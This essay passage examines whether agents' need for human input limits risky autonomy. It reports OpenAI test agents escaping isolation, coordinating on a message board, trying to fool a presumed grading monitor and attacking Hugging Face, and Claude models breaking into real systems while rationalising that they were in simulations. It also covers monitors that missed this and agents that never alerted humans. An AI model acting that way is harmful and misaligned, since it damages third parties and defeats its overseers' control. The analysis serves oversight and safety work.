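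The right share to check also changes over time. A manager who has just switched to a new model, or started a new kind of report, doesn't yet know $d$ and should check a lot. After several months without a serious mistake, checking 1% may be enough. The manager should do the checks personally, at least for the refund rule and other matters that nobody has written down, because a reviewing agent would have to guess the same things as the agent that wrote the report.

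## Does the need for human input act as a brake on risky autonomy?

The manager's limited attention holds back useful work, but it might also reduce harm. An agent that has to keep asking what people want can't do much on its own, and each time it stops, somebody has a chance to notice that something is wrong. If this protection is real, it exists without anyone having to design it.

The argument is strongest for long, harmful plans. Serious damage usually takes many steps, and an agent is likely to reach a choice that its instructions don't settle before it finishes them. If it stops there, it can do only as much harm as fits between two stops. An agent that stops every 45 minutes can go wrong for 45 minutes rather than a whole weekend. The need for human input also limits how much one person can do by running many agents. If someone starts a thousand agents and each regularly needs a person,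 their questions will pile up and the agents won't get a thousand times the work done.

Frequent stops could help even if the person isn't very attentive. Suppose the manager has a 10% chance of noticing a problem at each stop. After $k$ stops, the chance of having noticed it is

$$1 - 0.9^k,$$

which is 57% after eight stops. This assumes that every stop is a fresh chance. In practice, a manager who clicks through the first question will probably click through the eighth, and a question about time zones reveals nothing about what the agent has done with the customer records.

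### Risk and autonomy in ordinary use

The best support for the argument comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study, which found that Claude Code's requests for clarification increased with task complexity, and did so faster than users' interruptions. Anthropic describes this as Claude limiting its own autonomy, and recommends that other developers train their models to recognise uncertainty and raise it with people.

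The study also had Claude rate almost a million tool calls by other companies' agents for risk and autonomy, each on a scale from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 meant that a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 meant that the action could cause substantial harm. Anthropic then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores. Few groups scored high on both scales. These are some of the more extreme ones:

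| What the agents were doing | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that computer systems were working | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Installing fixes on live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Hiding code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |

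Apart from the last row, the agents with the most freedom were doing things that could cause little damage. Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest groups, including attempts to steal data, were security tests rather than real attacks. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 in the sample.

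These figures are reassuring about how people used agents in early 2026, but they don't show that the need for human input kept the risk low. Companies may have kept dangerous work away from agents or restricted what the agents could reach. The averages can also hide rare dangers, because one harmful action among a thousand routine ones barely changes a group's score. To protect privacy, Anthropic left out groups with too few customers, so a single customer's unusual and dangerous project wouldn't appear in the data. Anthropic expects agents to take on riskier work with more autonomy as their use spreads beyond software.

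The evidence has a more basic gap, because Anthropic compared how often Claude asked questions with how complex the task was, not with how much harm the task could do. A simple task can be much more dangerous than a complex one.

### Clear instructions for harmful actions

An agent needs clarification when its instructions leave something out, but the harm it can do depends on what it has access to. An agent that builds a shop's sales report might need to ask three questions, even though the report is unlikely to hurt anyone. If the shop's manager tells it to delete every order from before 2024, it needs no clarification, although the shop may need those orders for a tax inspection.

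The rule of asking when $eL$ (the chance of a wrong assumption, $e$, times the loss it would cause, $L$) outweighs the burden of asking has the same problem. If the instruction is perfectly clear, $e$ is close to zero, and so is $eL$, however large the loss. The rule therefore protects the manager from misunderstandings, but it doesn't protect anyone from an agent that knowingly breaks its instructions or a person who deliberately gives harmful ones.

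A criminal who uses agents will also answer their questions. The criminal's attention may still limit the agents, but the answers help the agents do more harm. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, the management scholar Davenport (2026) cites an Anthropic security report on hackers who already direct swarms of agents to investigate targets and write malicious software.

Agents need the least human input when they have a score to maximise, because they can use it to compare results and keep trying without anyone's opinion. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem could work in huge numbers for a similar reason. AI companies use scored tasks for much of their training and testing, often with nobody watching each agent. The most serious known incidents of 2026 happened in this kind of work.

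### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to break into a practice program in one specified way and retrieve secret text as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

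The instructions clearly allowed the agents to use only the specified way in and warned that any other would fail. Many agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but over 90% of those active on the message board at the time soon joined the attack. One summed up its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Agents were often right that their task was impossible. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the practice programs can't be broken into in the intended way. Many agents therefore looked for a way to trick the scoring system, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that system worked.

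The agents did lack information that a person could have given them. They had worked out how to forge the secret text but believed that an AI model would read a record of their work to check how they had obtained the text. They spent days trying to fool this model, but OpenAI wasn't using one. A short answer from an OpenAI employee could have removed the main reason for the attack, although it would also have told the agents that they could pass by submitting the forgery.

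Between July 7 and July 13, the agents posted more than 19,000 questions and requests to one another on the message board instead of asking people. The argument for a natural brake depends on agents taking their questions to a person, who then gets a chance to see what they are doing. These agents got their input from one another, so their questions helped the attack progress.

The agents even asked one another for permission. One proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but dropped the idea after another objected that this would mean manipulating a real person. Another time, an agent announced a plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. This resembled management by exception with no person involved.

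None of the agents tried to alert a human. METR searched about 1,300 records and found only three to six agents that had considered it. Some reasoned that reporting problems wasn't their task, and others that they had no user to tell. METR had to use AI to search the records, so it may have missed cases, but probably not enough to change the overall finding. OpenAI could add a simple way to report problems with little effort, though this wouldn't help with the many agents that never thought of reporting.

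A pause gives people time to find a problem, but they still have to find all of it. OpenAI had one good chance to do this when heavy activity by agents caused an outage on July 4. It opened a security investigation the next day, paused some of its tests and fixed the weakness that agents had exploited. It also switched to a new copy of the affected system, which erased the agents' earlier messages. It restarted the tests on July 7, and within a day the agents were exchanging messages again.

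The attack then moved faster than people could be expected to follow. An agent had found working Hugging Face credentials early on Friday, July 10, and at about 9:40 p.m. California time that day, it found a way to make the company's servers release data they shouldn't. By 9 a.m. on Saturday, hundreds of agents had joined and begun to take control of computers inside Hugging Face. Many agents stopped that evening, for reasons METR couldn't determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. If the only safeguard had been a manager who worked only on weekdays, the attack would have been largely over before the manager returned.

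Human attention also limited the investigation. Three outside researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises to study records that were often millions of tokens long. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had made up about 5% of the attackers. These agents tended to describe the attackers' behaviour too charitably, and they made mistakes that the researchers sometimes didn't notice for a long time.

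OpenAI's agents were involved in other incidents. Davenport lists an attack on the code-sharing site RubyGems in May and intrusions into a German programming site and several Australian government websites.

### Single agents with nobody to ask

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. The agents had no message board and didn't work together. The incidents comprised seven runs, each with one agent working for about 10 to 34 hours without a person taking part.

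These instructions did not specify which systems the agents were allowed to attack. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because its systems were reachable and its name matched the fictional target's. The model rarely questioned this assumption. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model was much less likely to continue. A person could probably have prevented the harm with a one-sentence answer, if the agent had asked and someone had been available.

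More information had less effect on Claude Mythos 5. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic reran the incident with stronger evidence, the model more often acknowledged that it might do real harm, but its behaviour didn't change much. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing its task.

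Biased reasoning is a serious problem for any safeguard that relies on the agent's own doubts. An overconfident agent may still doubt itself when it sees clear signs of a mistake, but a biased agent can explain those signs away, so it may be least likely to ask for human input when it has the most reason to. In one incident, an internal research model stopped after it concluded that it was on the real internet. But when Anthropic reran the incident, the model usually continued, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

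In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic hasn't yet studied this case as closely as the others. Even so, it suggests that giving every agent a way to stop and hand the task back unfinished would be an easy precaution.

Incidents this serious appear to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity. The incidents occurred in tests that told the models to carry out attacks, without the safeguards used in Anthropic's public products. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, newer models took severely harmful actions in about 30% of attempts, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. A sales agent is therefore unlikely to break into another company, but a 30% rate is too high to rely on the model's judgement.

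Someone who believes in the natural brake could fairly reply that the incidents only show what happens without it, because both companies had taken people out of the process. But this also means the agents' need for information didn't bring people back in, so any protection depended on the companies' decision to involve them.

### Guesses and the incentive to remove stops

An agent that lacks information can guess instead of stopping to ask. Agents often did this in the experiments with incomplete instructions, even when somebody was available to answer. The need for human input therefore slows careful agents, which notice their uncertainty and ask, but not the reckless ones that most need slowing.

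Companies also have good reasons to remove the remaining points where agents stop for human input. *On agent swarms*, a developer's post from av.codes, describes agents that keep stalling at steps that need a judgement call. One person can make only a handful of these decisions an hour, while a hundred agents may need one at once. The proposed solution is to have agents supervise other agents. Kilo, which sells coding tools, reports that swarms gave better results on hard problems at lower total cost because the agents shared what they learned. It also predicts that swarms will soon cause serious incidents outside the leading AI labs. Kilo sells a swarm product, so its praise is weak evidence about performance, but it does show the commercial pressure.

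A company may remove a useful stop because other people would bear most of the harm. Suppose a stop takes $5 worth of an employee's time and prevents one accident in every 10,000 stops. Preventing each accident then costs $50,000. If an accident does $80,000 of damage, the stop is worth keeping. But if only $20,000 of that damage falls on the company, it saves money by removing the stop. Harm also fell on others in the July attack, where OpenAI ran the test and Hugging Face was the victim. Fines or legal liability could give a company more reason to keep the stop.

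Anthropic found that existing models could handle more autonomy than users gave them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". Autonomy could therefore rise quickly without any new model if enough users and companies changed their settings.

### Stops that disappear and stops that someone enforces

Some stops exist only because the agent lacks information or ability. An agent asks about the time zone because it can't find the answer, and it won't need to ask once the manager saves the answer or a better model finds it in the accounts. People impose other stops deliberately. For example, a shop might require the manager's approval before an agent emails every customer, however good the agent is at writing emails. That stop remains when the model improves, as long as the shop enforces the rule.

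To tell a deliberate safeguard from a stop caused by the agent's limitations, a company can ask whether the agent would still stop if it could do the whole task perfectly. If not, the company shouldn't count the stop as a safeguard, because it might disappear with the next model without anyone deciding to remove it. Such a stop can still be useful in the meantime, but there is no guarantee of how long it will last or whether it will come at a dangerous moment.

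Questions about preferences the manager hasn't decided are likely to persist longest as models improve, because there is no answer yet for a better model to find. But the manager can tell the agent to use its own judgement, and will be more tempted to do so as the agent's guesses improve. A manager who answers a question about refunds also doesn't necessarily check anything else the agent has done.

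### Does human attention slow AI research?

The speed of AI research affects how long the need for human input will act as a brake. If agents need people's help to develop better agents, limited human attention slows progress towards agents that can do other work without stopping for input. If they don't need that help, those stops could disappear quickly.

Researchers disagree about how close AI research is to full automation. In *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) note that some observers see AI's growing role at leading companies as a sign that full automation is coming. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) caution that most of the existing data comes from benchmarks, which may not reflect how much real research AI has automated.

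Google DeepMind's own figures suggest that the need for human input is a strong brake. As Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company found in October that AI hadn't significantly sped up its progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Across Google as a whole, AI generated 25% of new code in October 2024 and 75% by 2026, with human developers reviewing it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*.

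The need for human input does not seem to be acting as a brake on autonomy at Anthropic. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and people supervised the work.

The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. If Claude leads a project and a researcher corrects it once, Anthropic could count the project as led by Claude, while DeepMind could count the resulting code change as one that needed a person. DeepMind's figure also counts a change that took a person five minutes the same as one that took all day.

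Both percentages are compatible with anything from a small to a large speedup in research. Suppose AI does its share instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. If AI's share is the 12% of changes that needed no human input, the work speeds up by a factor of $1/0.88$, or 1.14. If its share is 26%, the factor is $1/0.74$, or 1.35. But if AI also halves the time people need for the rest, the factors rise to 2.3 and 2.7.

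Human attention may not be the main limit. DeepMind credited the unusually high score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment. If researchers are waiting for computers to run their experiments, freeing up their time won't help much. A steady rate of progress could also mean that AI is helping more while the remaining problems get harder.

A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a more positive account of AI's role. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, and that it had helped the company release four versions of Gemini 4 between October 13 and November 18. That doesn't necessarily contradict the October report, since a company can release models more often without making faster progress overall. Kavukcuoglu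 also said that people would keep oversight of the process, but Google chose this brake and could loosen it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the natural brake on AI research to be gone soon. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. DeepMind's October report gives reason to doubt that this is happening everywhere. But the rise from under 1% to 26% at Anthropic took only six months, so it would be unwise to count on researchers' attention to limit progress for long. A deliberate slowdown, the exception in the forecast, could still act as a brake.

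The need for human attention may also slow some kinds of research more than others. Chan and colleagues ask whether automation speeds up work on AI capabilities more than work on safety. Agents can improve a model's benchmark score without asking anyone what "better" means, but deciding whether a model is trustworthy usually takes more human judgement. A shortage of attention could therefore delay safety research while capability research continues. Some safety work needs less human judgement, though. In the Anthropic project on weaker models supervising stronger ones, the agents had a score to improve and made rapid progress.

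A similar shift could happen in other sciences. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes checking AI-generated ideas as a new bottleneck and raises the question of how peer review will cope. The need for checking keeps people involved, but it doesn't make the research safe, because an agent or its user can act on an unchecked idea.

### Should somebody enforce a limit?

If agents' need for human input doesn't reliably limit risky autonomy, developers can limit it deliberately. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the 2026 paper on how oversight weakens overseers, argued for such a limit with other colleagues in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They argue that risk grows with autonomy, so developers shouldn't remove people altogether. On this view, developers should preserve an agent's need for a person even when a better model could do without one.

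It is hard to decide what counts as fully autonomous. Anthropic's runs of 10 to 34 hours took place in tests that people had designed and started. A company could also have one employee approve thousands of actions and claim that its agents weren't fully autonomous. To be effective, the rule would have to require people to scrutinize the actions they approve, which they often fail to do when they have too many to approve.

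Davenport argues that governments should outlaw large swarms of agents, because a person can stay involved with a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten", but nobody can follow what thousands are doing. Davenport draws on a Google DeepMind paper that applies the economist Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources to groups of agents and treats ease of monitoring as the most important condition for governing them. Davenport thinks people have to do the monitoring, while the DeepMind researchers hope that agents will monitor one another, though they admit that nobody yet knows how.

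A limit of ten agents wouldn't have prevented Anthropic's incidents, since each run involved only one agent. It may not have covered the July attack either. *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?* (Newport, 2026) points out that OpenAI seems to have launched many hundreds of separate runs at once, rather than one planned swarm, so a law limiting only agents that are meant to cooperate wouldn't have applied. Extending the law to all agents that share the same systems would have covered these runs, but it would also have banned much ordinary testing and harmless projects such as the Navier–Stokes run.

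The number ten is also hard to justify for every task, since the number of agents one person can supervise varies widely with the work. Still, Davenport is right that having more agents can make an incident worse. METR concluded that together the agents achieved things that even a long-running single agent probably couldn't have. Restricting which agents can communicate would address that danger more directly than limiting how many a company may run.

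Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan are less worried that autonomy will suddenly transform society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They urge institutional reform and more work on society's ability to withstand harm.

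Their argument is persuasive for work that depends on many people changing what they do. Even when a new model can work for longer, a hospital has to change its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes before it hands its diagnoses to agents. But the July attack didn't require any organisation to change. The agents had a score to reach and access to other systems, and they spread through Hugging Face within days. Slow adoption is therefore a better reason to expect gradual economic change than to expect few accidents. The case also supports the emphasis on withstanding harm, because Hugging Face eventually shut the agents out.

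Anthropic opposes laws that would require a person to approve every action an agent takes, but in its September assessment it supported coordinated limits on the pace of frontier AI development to give safety research time to keep up. These positions are consistent, because slowing the development of new models doesn't require anyone to approve an agent's individual commands. Anthropic benefits commercially from lighter rules on its agents, but the evidence on approval prompts supports its opposition to those laws.

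The incidents suggest that the most useful enforced limits don't need a person's attention at every step. A company can cut a test off from the internet, restrict which systems an agent can change, and stop a run after a fixed time unless someone renews it. It can reserve human approval for the few actions that can't be undone, and software can block other dangerous actions as they happen. Anthropic found that its newest blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents, and that the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents Anthropic studied closely.

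Such software needs its own tests. Another of Anthropic's monitors, which read the agents' reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. The barriers around the agents had also failed at both companies. Anthropic discovered its incidents only when it later searched its records.

People therefore still have to check the safeguards, but one check can cover many runs. Suppose an engineer needs four hours to confirm that a test environment can't reach the internet, and the company then runs 10,000 agents in it. The check takes about 1.4 seconds of human attention per agent. Reviewing each run for five minutes would take 833 hours, and the engineer would still have to notice any agent that had found a way out.
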